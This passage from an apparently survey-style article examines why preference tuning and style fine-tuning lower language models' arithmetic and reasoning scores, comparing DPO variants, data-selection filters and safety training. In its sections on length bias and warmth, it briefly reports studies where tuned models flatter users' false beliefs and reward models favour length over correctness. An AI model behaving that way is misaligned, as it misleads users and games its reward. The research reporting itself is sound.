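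| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

Qwen2's GSM8K score fell 61 points after DPO, the largest GSM8K drop described so far, even though the model was trained on the skill that the test measures. Its MATH score fell from 53.9 to 20.0. Llama 3 lost 16 points and Mistral lost 7, while DeepSeekMath's gain of 0.9 could be due to chance. A lack of mathematics in the training data therefore cannot be the only reason scores fall after preference tuning.

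Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO treating a solution as a single unit. A rejected solution to the bakery problem might multiply correctly and then add wrongly, and DPO makes both the correct multiplication and the mistake less likely. If the chosen solution opened with the same tokens, the increase and decrease in their likelihood would cancel, but solutions sampled separately usually differ in wording. Step-DPO, an earlier method, avoids this by putting the correct opening steps into the prompt and comparing only the first wrong step with a correct alternative.

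Full-Step-DPO trains on whole solutions but weights each step separately. A second model estimates the probability $r_i$ that step $i$ is sound, and the weight of a step in a rejected solution is $e^{-\gamma r_i}/\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}$, with $\gamma=0.5$. If a rejected solution has two steps, a correct multiplication scored 0.9 and a faulty addition scored 0.1, the addition receives 60% of the downward push and the multiplication 40%. In chosen solutions the sign of the exponent is reversed, so the steps rated most likely to be sound get the strongest upward push.

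That correction seems too mild to turn a 61-point loss into a one-point gain by itself. The weights also add up to one for each solution, so a rejected solution with many steps no longer affects training more than a chosen solution with few steps. This averaging may account for part of the improvement. Only the gains on Mistral and Llama 3, about 3.5 points each, are larger than chance would readily explain, but both step-based methods clearly prevented DPO's collapse.

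The scores do not prove that displacement caused the collapse. A model that stopped finishing its solutions, or wrote them in a form the scorer could not read, might also drop to 27.3. The shape of the loss also does not explain why DeepSeekMath was unharmed.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) in effect puts the edit-distance account to a severe test. It splits the solutions in GSM8K's training set into steps and makes a rejected version of each step by replacing every digit with a random one and leaving everything else the same, so that "14 × 12 = 168" might become "73 × 60 = 415". If a small edit distance were enough to cause harmful displacement, training on such pairs should have damaged arithmetic.

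Instead, scores rose on GSM8K. Falcon2-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 54.66 before any tuning, 55.43 after supervised fine-tuning on the correct steps, and 58.91 after DPO. With three corrupted versions of each step, it reached 59.29. DPO's gain of 3.5 to 3.9 points over supervised fine-tuning is close to the limit of what chance could produce, but nothing suggests a loss. Lahlou and colleagues also found that Mistral-7B performed better after training with digit corruption than before any tuning.

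Pairs that differed more gave worse results. When smaller language models wrote the rejected steps, Falcon2 scored 53.68 with Gemma-2B and 56.10 with Llama-7B. A higher score shows that any displacement did no net harm, but not that the correct steps became more likely. One likely reason for the lack of harm is that each pair covers a single step, with the earlier correct steps in the prompt. DPO therefore can't make those earlier steps less likely, and little text follows the changed digits. Step-DPO builds its pairs the same way and also avoided the declines.

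Yan and colleagues found that the source of the solutions also matters. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on MATH problems, and GPT-4 graded the results for correct answers and correct working. The smaller model's share of full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when both solutions in each pair were sampled from the 33-billion-parameter model, but fell to 26.8% when the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from another model. The probability of the rejected answers declined most slowly in the first case, as the researchers' theory predicts. But the larger model improved with both kinds of pair, from 44.5% to 47.5% with the first and 46.6% with the second, so pairs from outside sources do not always lower scores.

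### Changing the loss

If displacement causes the decline, a loss that penalizes the model for making the chosen answer less likely should reduce it. The simplest change is to add a likelihood term with weight $\lambda$, as CPO does. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, a loss that adds a reward for keeping the chosen answer probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also used a likelihood term when they repeatedly applied preference tuning to competing chains of reasoning.

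Yan and colleagues proposed Flex-DPO, which gives the two answers separate constants, $\beta^+$ for the chosen and $\beta^-$ for the rejected. With a small $\beta^-$, the model gains little from driving the rejected answer down. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, instead set a target for each answer. Writing $a$ for the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model and $b$ for the change in the rejected one's, their loss is

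$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b)+\Big(a-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(b+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the targets are a rise of 5 for the chosen answer and a fall of 5 for the rejected one. The next table applies these losses to the bakery example, using $\lambda=0.1$ for the likelihood term, and $\beta^+=0.1$ and $\beta^-=0.01$ for Flex-DPO. Numbers can be compared only within a column.

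| Right and wrong answers | DPO | DPO with likelihood term | Flex-DPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and −11 (start) | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 50.7 |
| −6 and −17 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| −14 and −25 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 0.83 | 162.0 |

DPO gives the two outcomes the same loss, while each of the alternatives gives the fall to −14 a higher loss than no training at all. The likelihood term does this only if its weight is large enough. With $\lambda=0.05$, the loss would still drop from 1.19 to 1.01 as the right answer became 55 times less likely. A weak likelihood term can therefore allow displacement, which may be one reason why losses with such a term have had such mixed results in the benchmark comparisons.

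Xiao and colleagues tested Cal-DPO on UltraFeedback with the Mistral model that Meng and colleagues had used. The chosen answers became less likely under DPO and more likely under Cal-DPO, as intended. Cal-DPO also had the highest GSM8K score of the losses compared, at 34.87. However, the GSM8K scores for the untuned model, DPO, IPO, SLiC and CPO match those of Meng and colleagues to the second decimal, so they may be copied. If so, different testing software could explain part of Cal-DPO's lead. Cal-DPO beat CPO by less than two points, which could be chance, and every model scored below 2.5% on the harder MATH test.

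The same paper tests DPO-Positive, but only on summaries, dialogue and film reviews. GPT-4 picked its summaries slightly more often than DPO's and its dialogue slightly less often. These results don't show how DPO-Positive affects arithmetic.

The likelihood term did not help in Lahlou and colleagues' experiment on maths pairs. ORPO, which includes one, scored 55.42 on the digit-corrupted steps, compared with 58.91 for DPO. The model had already learned the correct steps in supervised fine-tuning, so rewarding them again may have added little. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term to DPO did prevent the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than adding the term did.

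Won and colleagues changed the update rather than the loss. Their method, orthogonal gradient descent, follows the chosen answer's gradient after removing any part that would also raise the rejected answer:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\left(g_w-\frac{\max(0,\,g_w\cdot g_l)}{\|g_l\|^2}\,g_l\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the earlier values of 1, 4 and 1.5, the chosen answer gains 0.44 units and the rejected one stays where it was, whereas DPO lowered both. On Magpie-Pro the tax over the eight benchmarks was 0.2%, compared with 19.3% for DPO at $\beta=0.1$, and the win rates on Arena-Hard were almost equal, at 26.0% and 26.8%.

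On a second dataset the tax was again far smaller, 2.6% compared with 19.5%, but chat improved less. Orthogonal gradient descent won 27.1% of its Arena-Hard comparisons and the best DPO model won 32.6%, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The main baselines were DPO runs with different values of $\beta$ and different stopping points. Without a model trained only on the chosen answers, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the projection rather than from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

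### Preference data without mathematics

Displacement, the fall in the chosen answers' probability during training, explains a loss of arithmetic most directly when those answers are calculations. A dataset of advice, stories and summaries contains no calculations for the loss to make less likely, so any harm to arithmetic has to come through weights that both kinds of text use. Training might shift probability from careful explanations to less careful writing, which would also make the model worse at word problems. But displacement might not cause the harm at all, since both could result from how far training has moved the model from its starting point.

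The results on chat data fit both explanations and don't separate the effect of displacement from the effect of distance. Xiao and colleagues saw displacement in DPO training on UltraFeedback, and Mistral's GSM8K score fell after tuning on the same data. Won and colleagues found that the tax grew with displacement on Magpie-Pro.

Other evidence suggests that the form of the loss does not cause harm by itself. The DPO loss always depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, yet DPO raised GSM8K scores in the UltraFeedback experiments of Saeidi and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues. Meng and colleagues nearly eliminated SimPO's damage to Llama 3 by halving the learning rate, without changing the loss. An alignment tax can also occur without a DPO-style loss, since InstructGPT's scores fell on several public tests after reinforcement learning with a separate reward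 model.

A direct test would measure the log-probabilities of correct GSM8K solutions that are not in the preference data, before and after chat tuning. It would also compare models that have moved equally far from the reference model, some with displacement and some without. Won and colleagues' two models with similar Arena-Hard scores on Magpie-Pro come closest to this comparison. However, similar chat scores do not guarantee equal distance, and Won and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the chat answers, not of solutions to word problems.

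## Which preference data does the damage

If the form of the loss function does not lower arithmetic scores by itself, the preference pairs may matter as much. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a pair that predict how much general ability a model loses by training on it. They applied DPO to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of conversations in which people compared two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. They used the results to build BALIGN, a filter that discards the pairs with the highest predicted risk.

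### Three features of a pair

BALIGN's first feature is the reference margin, which compares how probable the two answers are under the reference model:

$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

The margin is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. Kim and colleagues expected harm at both extremes. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen answer, and further training changes the weights without teaching it much. If the margin is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference, which takes large changes to the weights. The risk score is the size of the margin, and for Llama a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one.

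At the first step, DPO gives every pair the same weight, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. When the margin is large and positive, the rejected answer also contains relatively unlikely tokens, which tend to produce large gradients. Pairs like this may therefore be prone to likelihood displacement, although the paper did not measure it.

The second feature is the difference in length, $\Delta\ell=|y_w|-|y_l|$, counted in tokens. Write $\bar r_w$ for the average change in log-probability per token of the chosen answer since the start of training, and $\bar r_l$ for the same average in the rejected one. The lead that DPO rewards then splits into two parts,

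$$m_\theta=\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the two averages and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length of the two answers. The first part comes from length and the second from the difference per token.

Suppose the chosen answer is the friendly bakery answer, which has the wrong total and 40 tokens, and the rejected answer is the terse correct one, which has 20. Training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.06 in the friendly answer and by 0.04 in the terse one, so the friendly answer gains 2.4 in total and the terse one 0.8, a lead of 1.6. If every token in both answers had gained the average of 0.05, the lead would still be 1.0, because the friendly answer is 20 tokens longer. The other 0.6 comes from the difference of 0.02 per token, multiplied by the average length of 30 tokens. When the rejected answer is longer, training can widen the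 lead by making every token in both answers less likely.

Kim and colleagues call the second part "quality-driven", but it covers anything that distinguishes the answers token by token, whether or not it reflects quality. In this example it would include both the cheerful tone and the wrong total.

The third feature is word overlap with general data. The researchers used TF-IDF, which emphasizes words that are frequent in one text and rare in others, to compare each prompt and chosen answer with samples of the abilities they wanted to preserve. They argued that shared vocabulary leads training to change the same model weights, so pairs with more overlap should interfere more with existing skills.

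### Training on one fifth at a time

To test the features, Kim and colleagues ranked the HH-RLHF pairs by one feature at a time, split each ranking into fifths, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Every fifth has the same number of pairs, so differences between them reflect the kind of data, not the amount. The table shows the average points lost across GSM8K, MMLU, ARC, HumanEval and IFEval.

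| Predicted risk | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The damage from extreme reference margins is concentrated in the last fifth of the pairs, which did four times as much harm as the fifth before it. The last fifth also improved alignment the least, by 1.75 points compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the other fifths. Alignment here is the share of held-out pairs for which the tuned model gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

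The result for length is less certain. The five-test average is noisy because HumanEval has only 164 problems. By the same kind of calculation as for GSM8K, two averages could differ by about 2.5 points by chance. The rise for length, from 0.38 to 2.19, is smaller than that and isn't steady, while the jump in the last fifth for reference margin is larger.

Word overlap did not predict the loss at all, contrary to the paper's argument about interference. HH-RLHF consists mostly of conversation, though, so even the fifth of the data with the most overlap may have little in common with a math word problem. Overlap did predict how well the model learned the preferences. The alignment gain fell from 3.80 points in the fifth with the least overlap to 1.67 in the fifth with the most, which is a reason to keep overlap in the filter.

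The paper doesn't report GSM8K scores separately for each fifth of the preference pairs. Its average scores show which pairs reduce the model's general ability, and arithmetic makes up 20% of each average.

### Fewer pairs or safer pairs

BALIGN adds the three risk scores together and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Kim and colleagues compared it with training on all the pairs and on a random 5%, using two models and treating the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. These are the averages over the same five tests:

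| Model and data | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 | 76.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 76.86 | 71.44 | 75.78 | 75.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 81.52 | 79.21 | 80.39 | 81.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 81.52 | 80.03 | 80.82 | 81.39 |

Using a random 5% of the pairs avoided most of the loss, though BALIGN, which the paper presents as a way to prevent forgetting, had the smallest loss in every row. On the harmlessness data, Llama lost 5.42 points with all the pairs, 1.08 with a random 5% and 0.93 with BALIGN's selection, so random sampling accounts for 4.34 of the 4.49-point reduction. In the other three rows it accounts for 58% to 73% of the reduction. BALIGN's advantage over random pairs, at most 1.23 points, is small enough to be chance in any single row, though it appears in all four.

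Training on 5% of the pairs also means far fewer updates. All the runs made three passes through their data in batches of 128, or about 1,000 updates for the full data and 50 for a 5% subset. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate used when SimPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score by 21 points. Training on the full data at a lower rate, or stopping early, might have done much less damage, but the comparison includes neither.

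Selection made a clearer difference to alignment. On the harmlessness data, Llama gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 45.25% of held-out pairs before tuning, 52.25% after training on a random 5% of the pairs, 53.92% after training on all of them and 56.07% after training on the 5% that BALIGN selected. Qwen's scores, in the same order, were 44.11%, 47.57%, 52.17% and 52.48%. BALIGN's selection matched or beat the full dataset on both models, which the random 5% did not. This measure only compares probabilities and does not test the answers the model writes.

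The appendix gives GSM8K separately:

| Model and data | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 | 85.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 84.91 | 76.57 | 82.79 | 84.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 84.08 | 83.85 | 84.00 | 84.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 84.08 | 80.74 | 82.34 | 83.85 |

Training on all the pairs lowered Llama's score by more than eight points on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, well beyond chance. Qwen showed no measurable drop on the helpfulness data and a drop of about three points on the harmlessness data, which is borderline. Training on a random 5% of the pairs kept every score within about two points of where it started, and BALIGN kept every score within one. BALIGN beat random sampling in all four cases, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance,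 but together they hint at a small real benefit for arithmetic. BALIGN also had an advantage because the researchers tuned its settings for each model on held-out data, while random sampling has no settings to tune.

When Llama was tuned on all the helpfulness pairs, its IFEval score also fell, from 80.55 to 70.68. This was a larger drop than on GSM8K, while MMLU and ARC fell by between two and three points. Many IFEval instructions concern format, and a model that follows them less reliably may also no longer end its solutions in the format a GSM8K scorer requires. Part of the eight-point loss on GSM8K could therefore again be due to format.

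A small subset of preference pairs can do as much damage as the full dataset if the pairs are poorly chosen. Kim and colleagues also tested LESS, a method that favours examples whose gradients resemble those of the target task. Llama scored 76.35 on GSM8K after training on the 5% of helpfulness pairs that LESS selected, almost the same as after training on all of them. With 5% of the harmlessness pairs, selected by another method called Selective DPO, the five-test average fell by 5.41 points, as much as with the full dataset. The number of updates was about the same as for the random subset, so the choice of pairs must have caused most of the difference.

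### Leaving out the difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Selective DPO in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argued that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and make its answers worse. They defined difficulty by how slowly a model learns to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one. Across 40 training runs with four models, 300 test pairs were learned in much the same order, even with different training data and random seeds.

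To measure difficulty without much compute, the researchers split the dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and record its loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this three times and average the results. Selective DPO then trains a fresh copy of the model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, starting with the easiest pairs.

Chat scores improved considerably. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B after tuning on UltraFeedback was 27.1% with Selective DPO and 15.1% with ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B reached 24.9% instead of 18.2%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours longer answers, and the uncorrected win rates did rise more. GSM8K told a different story. "Before" in this table means after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat:

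| Model | Before | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.71 | 30.40 | 14.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.57 | 54.81 | 48.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.43 | 82.79 | 80.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.93 | 44.43 | 43.67 |

Ordinary DPO lowered Mistral's score by ten points, and leaving out the difficult half of the data lowered it by another 16. Under Selective DPO, the other three models ended within two points of their starting scores, changes that chance could explain. Ordinary DPO raised the scores of all three, though only Llama's gain of 4.2 points is larger than chance would readily explain. Meng and colleagues, however, had measured a loss of almost eight points when they applied DPO to the same Llama checkpoint.

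Mistral's GSM8K score fell further when the model was trained on less of the data. It scored 14.48 after training on the easiest 50% and 28.58 after training on the easiest 60%. The higher score is about the same as with ordinary DPO and still 12 points below the score before tuning.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. Mathematics problems tend to be among the difficult pairs, so filtering them out also removes practice in mathematics. They also found that the tuned Mistral often reached the right number but gave it conversationally, without the marker that the scoring program requires.

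Loss of practice alone can explain why a model fails to improve, but not why it falls 26 points below its starting score. Something in the easy pairs must have lowered the score, and the difficult pairs must have offset part of the drop. The format explanation could account for much of it, but the paper does not report how many correct answers the program rejected. The partial recovery at 60% fits both explanations, because the restored pairs could have taught arithmetic, a plainer way of writing answers, or both. The researchers suggest adding more mathematical examples as one remedy.

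### What easy and difficult pairs contain

Gao and colleagues print a few pairs from each end of the difficulty ranking. The pairs come from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller dataset than UltraFeedback, so they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it for the Mistral result.

In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is written in baby talk, full of giggles and bouncing, and the chosen one is a plain reply. A model can learn to tell these apart by tone alone. Another pair, about 60% of the way from easiest to hardest, involves the sum 62944725 + 438869736559012. The chosen answer is a bare equation with the correct total, and the rejected one miscopies both numbers and then adds them wrongly. Training on this pair rewards correct arithmetic, but a filter that keeps only the easiest half would probably discard it.

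Some of the most difficult pairs have doubtful labels. One prompt asks only for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer supplies it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the coast at length. Another prompt asks the model to pick one of three options, and the chosen answer is excited chatter about the World Cup that doesn't pick any. Both labels seem to favor an elaborate manner over doing the task.

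To test whether wrong labels explained the harm from difficult pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs. Chat quality still declined, so mislabelling was not the main cause of that decline. They did not report GSM8K scores for this experiment.

A chat model would rarely write baby talk, so pairs like the three easiest probably have large positive reference margins. BALIGN would discard such pairs, while Selective DPO keeps them. That difference could explain why Selective DPO did so badly in Kim and colleagues' comparison, where it trained on only the easiest 5%. Neither paper checks how far the two rankings overlap.

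### Length in place of quality

Preference labels reward style in more than a few odd pairs, and the best-documented example is length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and used them to tune Llama-7B by reinforcement learning. The datasets were WebGPT, labeled by people; Stack, labeled from upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, made of synthetic pairs in which a model was instructed to write the worse answer.

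The researchers grouped answers of similar length and checked how much the reward improved within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on the number of tokens. Simulated annotators then compared the tuned model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Pairs where the longer answer is preferred | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
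|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in reward came from longer answers, whose average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. On all three datasets, a reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on the preferences. The simulated annotators may favour length, but that cannot fully explain this result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the untuned WebGPT model and kept the longest, the chosen answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they were longer than the answers produced by training on the length-only reward.

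The reward model favored longer answers much more strongly than the labels did. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the correlation between length and predicted reward was 0.72. Balancing the data by length removed this correlation, but the reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little from those pairs except to favor length, and a reward model like that can't reliably score a correct calculation above an incorrect one.

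The pairs that reward models learned most confidently were those in which the longer answer had won. This resembles the finding about easy pairs, but Gao and colleagues found that their easy and difficult examples overlapped heavily in length, so length is at most part of what makes a pair easy.

### Confidence and style

Human raters also favor confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several models, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

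The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models sound either cautious or authoritative, and checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), although Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused the other. These results suggest that a confident wrong answer can win a comparison, but the study did not measure how often this happens.

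The evidence that training passes this preference on to models is weaker. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model, which was not. But the two models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

Using models as judges does not remove the problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models on Arena-Hard for an overall verdict and separate scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style and 0.88 for correctness. The correlation for correctness is still high, partly because models that do well on one criterion often do well on others, so we cannot conclude from these figures alone that the judges ignored mistakes.

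A second experiment changed one thing at a time. The researchers took the answers of the highest-scoring model and altered them in a single respect, then had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A false statement lowered the model's score far less than brevity did. On the bakery problem, such a judge might well prefer the friendly answer with the wrong total to the two bare equations. But Arena-Hard prompts are broad, and a judge may penalize one wrong fact in a long reply less than a wrong final number. Feuer and colleagues also studied judges that score benchmarks rather than label training data, and those judges were models from 2023 and 2024. The finding is still relevant to training because GPT-4 produced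 UltraFeedback's preferences.

### From biased labels to lost arithmetic

None of these five papers directly links labels that reward style to a loss of arithmetic ability. The studies of length and assertiveness did not test arithmetic, and the study of judges did not test the effect of training on their verdicts. Kim and colleagues, who sorted their data into fifths by length difference, come closest. But their risk score treats a pair the same whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer, so it measures length imbalance, not a preference for longer answers. They also did not check whether the chosen answers were correct.

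A bias towards length might even help on word problems, because a longer answer has more room for the steps. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers dropped when its answers became shorter. A bias towards confidence or charm seems more dangerous because it could put wrong calculations among the chosen answers, but only if the dataset contains calculations.

The effect of the same labels also varies by model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DPO on UltraFeedback hurt Mistral's arithmetic but not Llama's. Biased labels may therefore have contributed to Mistral's decline, but they cannot explain it alone.

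## Fine-tuning for tone, imitation or safety

Developers can also teach a model a style without preference pairs, by training it to imitate answers written in that style. This style-focused fine-tuning is usually SFT. The data contain no rejected answers, and the loss falls only when the example answers become more likely on average. Unlike DPO, SFT therefore can't reduce its loss by making good answers less likely. Reasoning still declines after such training in several experiments, most sharply when the examples are short refusals, so the preference loss cannot be the only cause. However, training for a warmer tone has left arithmetic scores almost unchanged.

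### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get its abilities cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Most of their training data came from about 50,000 conversations users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Crowdworkers compared replies to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each, and rated about 70% of the tuned models' replies at least as good as ChatGPT's.

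The models had picked up the style thoroughly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model trained on the most data did the same 81% of the time, compared with 13% for untuned LLaMA and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 98% of the model's replies authoritative in tone, up from 57%. But scores on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, stayed flat or fell. These are the Natural Questions scores:

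| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The scoring may have exaggerated the mismatch. An answer on Natural Questions earns credit only if it exactly matches a stored one, so a correct name inside a friendly sentence could score zero. The third dataset had the opposite bias, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for answers of a few words. Format could therefore explain part of both the fall and the rise in scores. None of the three benchmarks is a dedicated arithmetic test, so the study shows mainly that a model can learn ChatGPT's style without gaining its abilities.

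### Warm replies

Fine-tuning a model to imitate ChatGPT changes content and style together. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came closer to changing style alone. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

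The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. When the user also stated a false belief, their error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. On GSM8K, however, all five models scored about the same as before. Their MMLU scores also stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b's fell by 8.6 points.

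A control experiment links the errors to warmth. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and fell by as much as 13. Reply length wasn't the main cause of the warm models' errors. Warm replies were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

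The training method helps explain why the models kept their arithmetic ability. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a small dataset of 1,617 conversations and 3,667 replies. The rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to leave equations and code unchanged and to add little text, so any worked steps in the original replies should have stayed in the training data. For the four open models, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and they tested the models after only two passes through the data.

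The GSM8K test was also favourable to warm models because its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no emotion or mistaken belief. A warm model might answer the bakery problem differently if the user added "I think it was 187", but Ibrahim and colleagues tried such additions only on the other question sets. Their results show that a warm model can still do the sum when simply asked, but they don't establish whether it would correct a user's wrong answer.

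### Training that changes opinions or behaviour

Two other studies from 2026 report GSM8K scores after training that changes a model's character more broadly. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* covers 20 versions of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on different data about subjects such as economics, music and food. Of these, 19 scored within one point of the original model's 94.6%. The exception, Food-Pseudo, scored 78.4%. The researchers connected this drop with the extreme shift in the model's dispositions, although the score alone doesn't show whether it calculated wrongly or answered in an unsuitable way.

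Arithmetic declined more when models were trained to behave like human participants in psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares eight such models with the versions they started from. GSM8K scores fell significantly in six of them, by 25 points in the smallest Qwentaur model (0.6 billion parameters) and by 12 in the 14-billion-parameter one. One of the three Llama-based models showed no change. The training used LoRA, so LoRA does not always prevent such losses. The decline may have been larger than with the warmth data because participants' responses in such experiments are often a single choice with no working, while the warmth data contained full replies.

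### The safety tax

The largest losses come from safety training of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with three such models, all built on Qwen-32B-instruct. Reasoning training had improved the models' test scores but also made them more likely to answer harmful questions. The researchers then used SFT to fine-tune all the weights of each model, with five passes through 1,000 safety examples.

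The researchers compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the thinking before each refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset, contain long reasoning about the particular request. The table gives results for s1.1-32B, the researchers' main model. The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

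| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.4 |
| Then tuned on DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.8 |
| Then tuned on SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.8 |

Tuning on DirectRefusal's short refusals made the model safe but lowered its average score on the three reasoning tests from 63.40 to 32.49, below its level before reasoning training. Tuning on SafeChain's reasoned refusals lowered the average from 63.40 to 56.31. By the published percentages, the model answered 586 of the tests' 728 questions correctly before safety training, 318 after DirectRefusal and 548 after SafeChain. The drop after SafeChain is a little more than chance would readily explain.

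With DirectRefusal, the other two models also lost about 15 points each on GPQA. With SafeChain, one of them lost 8 points and the other only 1. But SafeChain also improved safety less. It only halved the harmful answers from s1.1-32B and did not reduce them at all in one of the other models. The GPQA losses may be smaller partly because SafeChain changed the models' behaviour less.

Reasoning scores fell even though Huang and colleagues used no preference pairs and no reward model, so neither is necessary for such a decline. They cautioned that the result might not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning.

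### Refusals in the model's own words

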